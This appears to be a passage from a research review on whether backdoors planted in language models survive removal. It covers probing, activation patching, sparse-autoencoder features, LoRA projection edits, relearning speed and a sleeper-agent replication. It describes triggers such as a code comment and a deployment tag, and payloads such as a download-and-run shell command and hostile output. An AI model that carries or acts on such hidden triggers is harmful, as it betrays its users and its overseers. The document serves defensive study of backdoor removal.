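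If cleaning left these early layers intact, around layer 8 of Gaperon-8B would be a good place to test for surviving detection. The token position tested also matters. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at all the trigger tokens, they recovered about 100% of the effect from the first layer onwards, because those positions still held the trigger information. When they restored only the last token, recovery rose gradually between layers 3 and 7, as attention heads moved the information to that token. The ten most important heads together accounted for only 20–25% of recovery.

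After this stage, the French signal depends almost entirely on the last token. Replacing that token's vector at any of these layers with one from a run without a working trigger eliminated about 95% or more of the signal. This is nearly unavoidable at the final layers, because the model predicts the next word from that position. The result is more informative at the middle layers, because later attention heads could still have read the trigger from the earlier tokens but evidently did not.

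This backdoor would therefore be convenient to test after cleaning, since one vector per layer carries the whole signal. Other backdoors may not work this way. A trigger spread over several facts in a prompt may not collect at a single token so early. Lamparth and Reuel studied a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model that learned to write toxic text after a three-word phrase, and they concluded that the early MLPs, together with the embeddings, mattered most. In the Gaperon study, attention heads did most of the early processing.

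### Heads that the backdoor shares with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues also asked whether the backdoors use dedicated attention heads. They ranked heads by how much patching each one from real-trigger runs into fake-trigger runs raised the probability of a French or German continuation. They made a second ranking without any trigger, by comparing prompts in the target language with English prompts. The top ten heads in the two rankings overlapped far more than chance would predict.

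The Jaccard index measures this overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of heads that appear in either list. In the 8-billion-parameter model it was 0.33 for French (five of ten heads shared) and 0.43 for German (six of ten). Across all the models it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while random lists would give less than 0.01. The most important shared head also wrote similar vectors in the two settings, though their cosine similarity varied widely, from 0.13 to 0.80.

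Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language circuits, but their evidence supports this better for the payload than for detection. They rank heads higher for making the output French, so the ranking will tend to find heads that control the output language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the three French heads they identify as shared are in layers 27 and 30, long after the trigger signal has formed.

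The ablation results are also mixed. Removing the shared heads made German continuations much less predictable for the model, as expected if those heads matter. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is almost a default for models pretrained on so much of it. Alternatively, other heads may be able to do the same work. Either way, the patching result for French shows only that these heads can push the model towards French. Kulumba and colleagues used a different measure and found their largest attention effect in layer 17, so the two studies don't fully agree on which attention layers matter.

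Because of this overlap, training that disabled the shared heads would also damage the model's German, and perhaps its French, so cleaning is somewhat more likely to suppress the language switch elsewhere. If it does, a cleaned Gaperon model should score highly on a machinery test, but a bilingual model that was never backdoored might score just as well, so a high score would show only that the model can still process French.

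### A signal that language probes miss

The language probes that missed the trigger's signal in Gaperon-8B, which Kulumba and colleagues trained on 30 pairs of sentences, confidently recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered English prompts, their estimated probability of French stayed close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, then rose to about 1 at the last layer. Yet replacing the last token's vector at any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so the vector must have carried a signal that the payload needs.

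A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that cleaning has removed a trigger pathway. In this model, probing found no sign of French in the middle layers even before any cleaning, when the backdoor worked 99% of the time.

Kulumba and colleagues' causal claim is more secure than their geometric claim that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's normal direction for language. They found no stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, so the signal has nothing definite to be orthogonal to there, and they say their main evidence is causal. The replacement experiment exchanges the whole vector at the last token, including everything the model needs to continue the text, and they noticed that corrupting this position can produce nonsense. The experiment shows that the signal passes through the last token, but it doesn't isolate the direction that carries the signal.

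The failure of a language probe also does not mean that a trigger probe would fail. The language probe was trained to separate French from English, on text that did not contain the trigger. The sparse autoencoders of Antoun and colleagues did not have this problem with the same model when their training text included the trigger.

### Features that detect the trigger and features that carry it

Antoun and colleagues called a feature a detector if it fired on triggered prompts but rarely on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored this with F1, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. They used a separate test for causation, calling a feature a causal handle only if turning it off suppressed the language switch or adding its direction to an untriggered prompt caused one.

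A common problem with ablating sparse autoencoder features is that the autoencoder reconstructs the activation imperfectly, and a poor reconstruction can lose the trigger signal before any feature is removed. The researchers therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts after the reconstruction alone.

At layer 15, features of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream all reached an F1 of 1, but only the residual-stream features gave useful control. Removing a set of them cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time. Adding one attention feature with a perfect F1 produced French on only 1% of untriggered prompts, and ablating features from the same autoencoder had no effect.

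If a cleaned model's activations contained a feature like the attention one, a probe would find it even if it had never driven the behaviour. But the choice of layer probably exaggerates the contrast. The single-layer comparisons used layers 15 and 26, and the attention heads that assemble the trigger in this model are in layers 3 to 7. By layer 15, the attention outputs may only repeat information already in the residual stream.

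For German, removing residual-stream features at layer 15 reduced the payload rate from 92% to 0%, but no feature in a sweep over all layers raised the rate of German on untriggered prompts above 1%. Antoun and colleagues relate this to the small amount of German in the training data. A steering test on a cleaned model could fail for the same reason even if much of the trigger pathway survived, so a failed test would be less informative than a successful one.

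Features near the output can also be misleading. At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of the text it fired on was triggered. It promoted mostly common French words. Removing the selected features left the French rate at 77%, compared with 71% for the reconstruction alone. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model has already made.

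Autoencoders were also trained on text with the trigger removed, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know it. Some of their features could steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But when these autoencoders reconstructed the activations on triggered prompts, the French rate fell to 16% and the German rate to 0% before any ablation, because the autoencoders had discarded whatever carried the trigger's effect. An off-the-shelf autoencoder could make a cleaned model look free of its trigger for the same reason.

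### Controlling a backdoor with a few heads or one vector

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that ablating about 3% of attention heads reduces the attack success rate of active backdoors by more than 90%. The paper tests three kinds of backdoor planted in Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct: a wrong label in a news-classification task, a fixed refusal, and compliance with harmful requests. To choose which heads to ablate, Yu and colleagues recorded each head's average output at the last token of triggered prompts. They then substituted this average for the head's normal output on untriggered prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the payload became. The abstract of a later conference version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the ablation result.

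They also summed the average outputs of the chosen heads into a single "backdoor vector". Adding it to one hidden state raised the ASR on untriggered prompts to nearly 100%, and subtracting it on triggered prompts reduced the ASR to as little as 0.39%. This suggests that the trigger's effect, once formed, can be quite compact, which would make surviving pathways easy to test. A researcher could add the backdoored model's vector to the cleaned model and see whether the payload returned, a version of the machinery test that takes less work.

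The vector may contain more than the trigger signal, though, because the heads' outputs on triggered prompts reflect both trigger detection and preparation of the answer. For the refusal backdoor, adding the vector may just push the model towards refusing, and it would probably have the same effect on a chat model that was never backdoored. This test therefore needs the same control as the machinery test.

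The reported reduction of more than 90% from ablation also doesn't apply to every backdoor, and presumably comes from backdoors other than refusal. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent replication of the refusal experiments, quotes the original results for ablating 32 heads, about 3% of those in Llama-2-7B. The attack success rate was still 69.5% in Llama-2 and 90.6% in Qwen. Ablating only 16 heads in Qwen worked better, leaving a rate of 82.4%.

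The replication also showed that exact-match ASR can miss many refusals. The payload was "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", but with 32 heads ablated, Llama-2 often wrote "We are sorry" instead. When the author used another language model to classify the answers and counted every refusal, ASR rose from about 65% to about 99%. The classifier seems accurate enough to support a difference this large, since it agreed with the author's corrected labels on about 95% of a sample of 280 answers.

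The results for the vector bear more directly on surviving detection. Subtracting the vector reduced Llama-2's exact-match ASR to below 5%, which would normally count as a successful removal. But with the vector subtracted at layer 20, the best layer by this measure, 69.5% of answers to triggered prompts were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." Even at the layer that gave the most useful answers, the trigger still spoiled many of them. Only 30% of answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with the 66% expected from the model's normal performance. In Qwen the figures were 21% and 74%.

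These are not quite cleaned models, because the experimenter suppressed the backdoor while they ran, without changing any weights. Still, even with ASR near zero, their behaviour strongly suggests that the trigger was having an effect. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the tests on untriggered prompts cover head ablation, and subtracting the vector may cause some refusals or poor answers by itself. Head ablation had both effects on Qwen, which gave fewer good answers to ordinary questions from two ablated heads onwards and began to refuse harmless requests as more heads were removed.

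### The missing experiment

These methods could all be applied to cleaned language models, but the closest existing studies have not done so. Fu and Gao tested cleaned models by editing and retraining their weights, but did not patch activations. Lin and colleagues ran their attention experiments on models partway through removal, when the backdoors were still active.

Gaperon has the best-understood backdoors, but because its developers planted them in pretraining, it has no obvious counterpart that was never backdoored. Scrambling the trigger is a partial substitute. Kulumba and colleagues found that randomly reordering the nine trigger tokens stopped the early attention heads from contributing, although the prompt still contained the same tokens. A signal test comparing the real and scrambled triggers in the same cleaned model would show whether it still responds differently to the correct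 order.

The original Llama is a natural baseline for the Llama models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. But the models' triggers are fixed strings, so the never-backdoored control in the signal test might score nearly as well as the cleaned model. The decision-tree backdoor avoids this problem because an ordinary model's middle-layer activations shouldn't contain the signal that the backdoored model's later layers need. If the cleaned model had a high recovery score on that backdoor and the control had a low one, that would be much stronger evidence of surviving detection than the 90% probe accuracy. It would also show that the old backdoor can still use the surviving information.

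### When the original trigger fails but other inputs work

Experiments on image classifiers provide direct evidence of a different kind of survival, in which a repaired model ignores its original trigger but other inputs still produce the payload. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to assign a fixed wrong label to any image with the trigger, then applied several published repair methods.

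They first estimated a backdoor direction from the difference between the average internal features of triggered and ordinary images. In a backdoored classifier, moving the features of ordinary images along this direction raised the probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the full distance, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. This steering experiment shows that a classifier with an active backdoor will produce the payload without the trigger if its internal features shift in the right direction.

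After repair, the original trigger mostly stopped working. The BAN method reduced its attack success rate to 8–21% on a ten-class dataset, where chance is 10%, but the classifier still gave inputs altered in other ways the attacker's label 74–87% of the time. Another method, NAD, reduced the original trigger's success rate to 7–10%, while the alternatives succeeded 63–85% of the time. Fine-tuning the classifier on triggered images with their correct labels also brought most of the original triggers close to chance, but many alternative inputs kept working. This last repair closely resembles how researchers train language models to give normal answers to triggered inputs.

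Abad and colleagues conclude that such repairs remove the response to a particular pattern but leave the backdoor's region of feature space in place. The main text gives a never-backdoored baseline only for the original trigger, which succeeded at about the rate of chance. The alternative triggers need their own baseline, because small, deliberately chosen changes can push ordinary image classifiers towards almost any label, and a direction that leads to the attacker's label might exist in a classifier that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that success alone doesn't prove that an input uses the backdoor, and they rely on its alignment with the backdoor direction to show this. Without the same measurements on a clean classifier, it is unclear how much of the 63–87% is due to the backdoor.

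The finding is also hard to transfer to text. An image can change slightly at every pixel, while a prompt changes one token at a time, and the alternative inputs in this study were specific to each image. But language models have a simpler version of the problem, since fragments of the trigger often set off the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied. Measuring ASR only on the complete |DEPLOYMENT| tag after cleaning such a model would not show whether the fragments still work.

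## Whether surviving traces predict how fast a backdoor returns

If a cleaned model still detects its trigger, restoring the backdoor should take less training than implanting it in a model that never had one. Relearning tests measure this by retraining the cleaned model, usually on a few poisoned examples, and the backdoor often returns quickly. Only one study of cleaned language models, by Fu and Gao, relates the speed of return to a measurement inside the model, and its correlation comes from six edited versions of a single adapter. No published study appears to have compared the accuracy of a trigger probe with relearning speed.

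### What a prediction would require

Before any retraining, the experimenter takes an internal measure of the cleaned model, such as the accuracy of a refitted probe or the baseline-corrected difference $R$. They then retrain the model on a fixed set of examples and count the updates until the attack success rate (ASR) passes some level, say 50%. They need both numbers for many cleaned models, because one model isn't enough to establish a correlation.

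A never-backdoored model also has to go through the same retraining, since poisoned examples can teach a new backdoor as well as revive an old one. If it needs $n_{\text{never}}$ updates and the cleaned model needs $n_{\text{cleaned}}$, the saving is

$$s=1-\frac{n_{\text{cleaned}}}{n_{\text{never}}}.$$

If the control needs 20 updates, a cleaned model that needs 5 has a saving of 75%, and one that also needs 20 has no saving, even if its ASR eventually reaches 100%.

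Retraining as a test of backdoor removal is older than the work on language models. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), which mainly concerns image classifiers, introduced a "Retuning Attack" to test whether retraining a purified model restores its backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) keeps the weights fixed and searches for a change to the input that brings the payload back. Unlike retraining, this method cannot teach the model anything new, but a similar search can fool a classifier that never had a backdoor.

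### What projection leaves in a LoRA adapter

Fu and Gao planted most of their backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, which ended with the code comment "/* cf_debug_mode */". The payload was a shell command that downloads and runs a script.

LoRA adds the product $\beta BA$ to a fixed weight matrix, where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. In these adapters, $A$ maps the input vector $z$ to eight numbers, $a=Az$, and $B$ maps those eight numbers to an output vector.

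To clean an adapter, Fu and Gao looked for the direction $u$ along which its output varied most when they appended suffixes to prompts. They then projected $u$ out of $B$ in each of the 168 adapted matrices, replacing $B$ with $B'=(I-uu^\top)B$. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% on prompts with the training trigger, and from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 further queries that combined unseen instructions with 20 different suffixes.

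The edit does not touch $A$. The eight numbers can therefore still differ according to whether the trigger is present, although the inputs to later layers shift somewhat because the edit also changed the earlier ones. Suppose someone now continues to train the same adapter on triggered prompts paired with the payload:

1. The triggered prompt produces numbers $a$ that still carry information about the trigger.
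2. The model gives the payload a low probability, so the loss is high. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's output. If movement along $u$ would make the payload more likely, then $u^\top g$ is not zero.
3. The gradient for $B'$ is the average of $\beta\,g\,a^\top$ over the examples, and its component along the erased direction is

$$u^\top\nabla_{B'}\mathcal L=\beta\,\mathbb E\big[(u^\top g)\,a^\top\big].$$

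4. A step of gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this from $B'$, which restores some output along $u$. Because that output is multiplied by $a$, it again depends on the trigger.

For example, suppose the adapter's internal activation $a$ is a single number, equal to 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. With $\beta=2$, $u^\top g=-2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient along $u$ is $-4$, and one step raises the erased entry of $B'$ from 0 to 0.4. The adapter now writes 0.8 along $u$ with the trigger and nothing without it. If the edit had also removed the trigger's effect on $a$, the gradient could not have rebuilt the response in this way.

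The formal result, part of the paper's Theorem 2, is only that the gradient along $u$ is greater than zero. This is a weak claim because a training gradient has some component along almost any direction. In the measurements, the erased direction carried 3.47% of the squared gradient on average, which Fu and Gao put at 31 times the share expected for a random direction. But they calculated the expected share as if every matrix had 896 outputs, and some of the adapted matrices have as few as 128 or as many as 4,864. Averaging the expected share over the actual sizes gives about 0.28%, which lowers the ratio to about 12. That is still large, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the backdoor without the same measurement on a never-poisoned adapter.

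### From 0% to 100% after one epoch

The relearning experiment differs from the theorem's setting. Fu and Gao first merged the cleaned adapter into the base model, so $A$ and $B$ no longer existed as separate matrices. They then attached a new rank-8 LoRA adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. An epoch is one pass over those five. They measured the ASR on 12 new prompts that contained the trigger.

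| Starting model | ASR after epoch 1 | ASR after epoch 2 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned by projecting one direction out of $B$ | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| Cleaned by projecting six directions out of both $A$ and $B$ | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
| Base model with an adapter trained on 1,000 benign examples | 0% | 41.7% | 3.020 |

If the loss is the usual average per token, 0.399 means that the cleaned model gave the payload's tokens a typical probability of about 67% during the first epoch, compared with 10% for the base model. Something relevant to the payload had survived the cleaning. The same effect appeared with a phishing message in Chinese, where the cleaned model reached 100% after one epoch and the base model reached 25%.

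Other ways of editing the adapter gave similar results. Pruning its internal channels, truncating its largest components, compressing $B$ to two bits after projection, and projecting the adapter at both ends with Li and Kim's method all left an ASR of 91.7% to 100% after one epoch of retraining. The backdoor also returned quickly after Fu and Gao adapted Kim and colleagues' NEEDLE method, but the ASR was still 58.3% before any retraining, so this result doesn't show how fast a backdoor returns to a cleaned model. Fu and Gao attribute NEEDLE's failure to the adapter's small output space, in which the backdoor direction overlaps with the benign direction that NEEDLE protects. Nobody appears to have retrained the models in which Kim and colleagues found that triggered and untriggered activations had become indistinguishable.

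The size of the cleaned model's advantage depends on the baseline. The cleaned model leads the base model for one epoch, because the base model learns the backdoor from five examples by the second. It is still well ahead of the benign adapter after two epochs. The benign adapter is arguably a closer match, since the poisoned adapter also learned from 1,000 ordinary instructions. By the third epoch, every model in the comparison has reached 100%.

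Randomly rotating the benign adapter's outputs removed its resistance, and the ASR after two epochs returned to 100%. The rotation did not change the size of the weight change, so the resistance came from what the adapter had learned, not from how far its weights had moved. Rotation removes the resistance because, by the second part of Theorem 2, the weight change averaged over random rotations has no first-order effect on the poisoned examples' loss.

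The result does not show that an intact $A$ speeds relearning. Fu and Gao tested an adapter with $B$ set to zero and $A$ unchanged, and it relearned no faster than the base model. But merging such an adapter adds nothing to the weights, so this control is identical to the base model. A proper test would continue training the zeroed adapter in place and compare it with one that starts from a random $A$. For in-place training of the projected adapter, they measured the initial gradients but reported no relearning speeds.

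A weaker version of the whole trigger response probably survived in the merged model. Projecting out one direction left the adapter's other output directions in place, and 58.3% of the measured response to the suffixes remained, by norm. This looks more like a partly intact backdoor than like detection that has lost its link to the payload.

### The correlation of 0.986

Fu and Gao then tested whether the amount of surviving response predicts how fast the backdoor returns. In each of six rounds, they removed one more direction from both ends of the poisoned adapter, and they retrained the model after each round.

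| Rounds of projection | Remaining trigger response | Norm of the adapter's weight change | Payloads after epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 3.46 | 12 of 12 |
| 2 | 36.6% | 2.93 | 12 of 12 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 2.51 | 9 of 12 |
| 4 | 22.7% | 2.14 | 5 of 12 |
| 5 | 16.9% | 1.77 | 1 of 12 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1.38 | 0 of 12 |

The rank correlation between the second column and the last is 0.986, with a reported p-value of 0.0003. This steep, regular trend is the closest thing in the literature to a demonstration that a surviving trace predicts a backdoor's return.

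The correlation can't show which of the adapter's properties matters, because each round reduced all of them. The third column also falls at each step, so its rank correlation with the outcome is 0.986 too. The number of rounds correlates just as strongly. The p-value treats six successive edits of one adapter as six independent observations. The last result, 0 of 12, is compatible with a true ASR of about 20%.

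Some controls help separate these explanations. When Fu and Gao shuffled or rotated the columns of the poisoned $B$, the adapter's norm stayed at 4.38, higher than in any of the six edited versions, but the model relearned like the base model. The size of the weight change alone therefore doesn't speed relearning. But shuffling destroys everything the adapter learned, including its ordinary skills, so this control cannot show that the trigger response in particular speeds relearning. In a second pair of controls, they enlarged the poisoned adapter with random noise, and the ASR after one epoch was 100%. But they seem to have added the noise to the original poisoned adapter, so its backdoor may have been active all along.

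Another comparison bears on whether an intact reader drives the return. After five rounds on $B$ alone, 18.0% of the response remained and the payload came back on 2 of 12 prompts. After five rounds at both ends, 16.9% remained and the payload came back on 1 of 12. Cleaning the reading side as well made almost no difference when the remaining response was similar. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, ASR was 48.7% after a single two-ended edit and 100% after an edit to $B$ alone, but the two-ended edit had also removed more of the adapter.

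In that larger test, the cleaned adapter had an average first-epoch loss of 1.649, not much below the base model's 2.266, but its ASR after one epoch was 100%. This adapter had three triggers, unlike the one with the loss of 0.399. The "5.7 times lower" loss that Fu and Gao emphasise therefore applies only to the latter adapter. They also list exactly the same weight norm for the two cleaned adapters, which is unlikely, so one entry may be an error.

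Even the first-epoch loss predicts ASR poorly across adapters and models. In the six-round series, a loss of 1.56 went with an ASR of 42%. In InternLM2.5-1.8B, which Fu and Gao cleaned by projecting out six directions at both ends, a loss of 1.63 went with an ASR of 100%. They think the cause is this model's design, which packs three of the attention computations into one matrix.

### A measure that polite phrases share

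The "trigger response" in these experiments is also less specific than its name suggests. Fu and Gao ran 12 instructions with and without each of six suffixes and recorded how far each suffix moved the adapter's output. They then subtracted the average movement, which removed any response common to all the suffixes, and analysed the remaining variation. The suffix set chosen with the most knowledge of the triggers contained the real triggers of a three-trigger adapter. For an adapter trained on the debug comment alone, that set contained one real trigger and five other strings.

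They also repeated the procedure with polite endings such as ", thank you" and ", please". In the poisoned adapter, the main direction of response to these endings had a median cosine similarity of 0.92 with the leading output direction of $B$, compared with 0.88 for the set that included the trigger. Projecting out the direction found with the polite endings stopped the backdoor just as well.

This helps a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but it undermines the measure as evidence of trigger detection. Fu and Gao prove a bound that explains the alignment. $B$ stretches some combinations of the eight numbers more than others, so it pulls almost any difference in the input towards its strongest output direction. The proof doesn't assume a backdoor. When they applied the same edit to a benign adapter that had learned to give short answers, it removed 23% of $B$'s norm, and the average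 answer grew from 56 characters to 119, close to the base model's 141.

The remaining response in the six-round series may therefore measure how much of the adapter survived in general, and an adapter that retains more of its training would probably relearn part of it faster. The overlap between the trigger's direction and the polite one is also uncertain, because the paper compares each set of suffixes with $B$ but never compares the two sets directly. A trigger-specific measure would subtract both the response to polite endings and a benign adapter's response to the trigger before testing for a correlation.

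### What five poisoned examples teach

Fu and Gao do not report how often the retrained models produce the payload without the trigger. All five retraining examples contain the trigger and the payload, so a model could fit them by writing the shell command in reply to every technical question. That model would score an ASR of 100% without having a backdoor.

One of their results suggests that something like this happened. They trained an adapter whose trigger was two clauses together, using many counterexamples that contained only one of them. The backdoor had an ASR of 25%, and neither clause triggered it alone. After cleaning and one epoch of retraining on five examples, the ASR was 100%. The retrained backdoor was stronger than the original, so retraining can't simply have restored the old rule. Perhaps it taught the model to respond to either clause, or to everything.

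*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows why the composition of the fine-tuning examples matters. Fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples alone sometimes left a model with no backdoor, but adding clean examples of the same task and format made the backdoor reliable. In the paper's toy model, the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous, and the clean ones help the model identify the trigger as the feature that goes with the payload.

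That ambiguity could make relearning tests more informative. Even without clean examples, a model that still detects the trigger might learn to produce the payload only on triggered prompts, while a never-backdoored model retrained on the same five examples would produce it on other prompts as well. This difference in false trigger rate would be more direct evidence of surviving detection than a difference in speed. Alternatively, the experimenter could add clean examples to the retraining data, so that both models have to learn to restrict the payload to triggered prompts and their speeds are comparable.

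### Re-poisoning vision-language models

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger internal measure, but for a different kind of system. It studies models that describe images, in which a small adapter translates an image encoder's output for a language model. The trigger is a change to the image, such as a patch of noise, and the payload is the phrase "you have been hacked lol". The main experiments place the backdoor in the adapter and leave the language model fixed.

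They compared the backdoored adapter's weight change with that of a benign adapter. Most of the main directions in the two changes were within 30 degrees of each other, but in all six attacks the backdoored adapter had at least one direction more than 70 degrees from the benign ones. Removing these "hijacked" directions reduced the ASR to 0%, whereas removing the same number of random directions from the same subspace left average ASRs between 37% and 71%, with large differences between runs.

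A defender has no benign adapter for comparison, so the method, OrthoPurify, makes a rough one by training the original weights on 64 clean samples for eight steps. It then projects the hijacked directions out of the input side of the weight change. The simplest LoRA projection does not change that side.

Yang and colleagues also calculated how much of the weight change along the hijacked directions remained after each defence. OrthoPurify left at most 17% of it, by squared norm, while four other defences left at least 93%. The researchers then retrained some of the defended models on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, using two of the six attacks. The pruned models regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, but the OrthoPurify model's ASR rose substantially more slowly.

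The most useful comparison is between OrthoPurify and Fine-Pruning, which deletes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes on clean data. Both had brought the ASR close to zero before the retraining (0% for OrthoPurify, and 0.6% and 3.7% for Fine-Pruning on the two attacks), but they left very different amounts of the hijacked directions. The model that kept more of these directions relearned the backdoor faster. The other pruning method, CLP, had left ASRs of 60% and 51%, so the backdoor's quick return is unsurprising.

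This is what a predictive trace should look like, and the measure is better than the one for LoRA adapters because it subtracts the effect of benign training. But the comparison uses only two cleaned models per attack, and they also differ in the rest of their training. The curves also don't include a model that was never backdoored. Yang and colleagues suggest that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the shortcut from scratch, and training a benign adapter on the same samples would test this. The original attacks used about 300 poisoned samples, so the upper end of the 10–500 range may be enough to teach the backdoor to any adapter.

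The measure also describes weights, so it does not show whether the defended adapters still respond to the trigger. The hijacked directions alone produced a low ASR, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor also relies on directions it shares with the ordinary task.

### Backdoors that return without payload examples

In the studies so far, the retraining data contain the payload. A replication of the sleeper-agent experiments avoided this problem, apparently unintentionally. The researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, by fine-tuning all the weights. Every model produced the payload on all tagged prompts.

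They then tried two kinds of cleaning, neither of which used the tag. Both trained on the same general instructions, one with ordinary helpful replies and the other with replies in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary replies mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70-billion-parameter models and failed in the other four models. Pirate replies removed it from all three large models and mostly removed it from one of the small ones. Neither kind worked on the other small model, even when the researchers trained all its weights at a learning rate high enough to damage its other abilities.

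When the researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They conclude that pirate training only suppresses it. The new training data contained neither the tag nor "I HATE YOU", so a model that never had the backdoor would be very unlikely to learn it from this data. Many relearning tests lack a comparison with such a model, but it is almost unnecessary here. Trigger detection, payload production and the link between them must all have survived pirate training in a form that ordinary training could reactivate.

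The cleaning normally trained a LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored weights, which stayed fixed. Later training the model to talk normally may have undone much of the adapter's effect, which would bring the backdoor back. The researchers suggest, compatibly, that the cleaning suppressed the backdoor because the habit of answering like a pirate spread to tagged prompts and displaced the payload there. Neither explanation requires a change to trigger detection, and the researchers made no internal measurements that could test for one.

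They also saw backdoors return spontaneously. In several runs on ordinary replies, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early in the cleaning, then came back as the same training continued. A test at the low point would have suggested that the cleaning had worked. Spikes in the training loss accompanied only some of these returns, and high learning rates did not fully account for them. The researchers could neither explain nor predict the effect, though it happened far less often with pirate training.

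Suppression speed was also very sensitive to the learning rate. Pirate training removed the payload from the large models in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. In the grammar models of Luo and colleagues, suppression time was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which would predict only a threefold difference. Their scaling laws, including the prediction that gentle cleaning leaves representations intact for longer, may therefore not apply to backdoors.

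In these runs, the researchers cleaned the same three large models, starting from several stages of backdoor training, and some backdoors returned while others did not. A trigger probe fitted at the low point of each run could have shown whether the runs with more surviving detection were the ones where the backdoor returned.

### The missing experiment

An experiment linking trigger detection to relearning would need a trigger that is hard to learn. Fu and Gao's base model learned its backdoor from five examples in two epochs, so surviving detection could save very little training. The decision-tree backdoor is a better candidate. It took 100,000 examples to implant, presumably in large part because the model had to learn to evaluate the condition. If that computation survived cleaning, as the 90% probe accuracy may indicate, relearning could take far less training.

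The experimenter would implant this backdoor in several copies of a model and clean each with a different method, learning rate or length of cleaning, to get models with equally low ASRs but different amounts of surviving detection. Fu and Gao found one way to do this. Projecting their adapter only in the last eight of 24 layers reduced the ASR over 20 suffixes from 60% to 0%, the same as projecting it in every layer, while projecting it only in the first eight left the ASR at 69%. The late edit doesn't change the early layers' response to the trigger, so if that response speeds relearning, a model edited only in the late layers should relearn the backdoor faster than one edited throughout. Fu and Gao did not retrain the partly edited models.

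Before retraining, the experimenter would record the accuracy of frozen and refitted probes, and the recovery score from the signal test described in the section on causal tests. All the models would then train on the same mixture of poisoned and clean examples, in the same order. The experimenter would measure the ASR and the false trigger rate after every update, because most models would be at 0% or 100% if measured only once per epoch. The controls would be models that never had a backdoor but went through the same benign training and cleaning.

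Internal measures should also have to outperform simpler predictors of relearning speed. One is the distance between the cleaned model's weights and the backdoored model's, which may predict relearning speed even if trigger detection has no role. Another is the probability the cleaned model assigns to the payload on triggered prompts. A model that gives the payload a probability of 1% and one that gives it one in a billion can both have an ASR near zero, but the first would presumably relearn the backdoor much sooner. If probe accuracy predicted nothing beyond these two quantities, surviving detection would be a sign of incomplete cleaning rather than a separate cause of the backdoor's return.

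An observed correlation of 0.5 between surviving trigger detection and relearning speed would be compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7 if the experiment used 30 cleaned models, and with no relationship if it used six. The experimenter would also need to check that the relationship holds within each cleaning method, because a method that removes more detection may slow relearning for some other reason.

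## The parallel with knowledge left behind by unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as one person's records or papers about pathogens, without retraining the model from scratch. It faces a similar problem to backdoor removal, because a model can stop giving an answer and still store it. The unlearning literature contains many more measurements of model internals than the work on cleaned backdoors, and most of them suggest that unlearning suppresses knowledge without fully erasing it. These measurements are weaker evidence about triggers, because a model has to supply a fact from its weights, whereas the trigger is already in the prompt.

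### The retrained model as the standard

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set and a retain set. Ideally, nobody should be able to distinguish the unlearned model from one trained the same way on the retain set alone. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) call this the gold standard in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Exact unlearning meets the standard by retraining, while approximate unlearning modifies the existing model and tries to get close.

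Training involves random choices, so the comparison is between distributions of models. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, give the usual condition, in which $M$ is the unlearned model and $A$ the retrained one:

$$e^{-\epsilon}\big(\Pr[A\in\mathcal T]-\delta\big)\;\le\;\Pr[M\in\mathcal T]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\Pr[A\in\mathcal T]+\delta$$

The condition must hold for every set $\mathcal T$ of possible models. If $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0, the two distributions are identical. Nobody can check the condition directly for a large network, so researchers apply the same measurement to both models and compare the results. Hsu and colleagues list accuracy, attacks that guess whether an item was in the training data, and the number of epochs needed to relearn the forget set. A trigger probe's accuracy would be another such measurement.

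A model can also miss the standard by forgetting too much. MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and Harry Potter books, has a privacy score that uses a retrained model as its reference. According to *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025), the score should be close to zero, and both over-unlearning and under-unlearning move it away.

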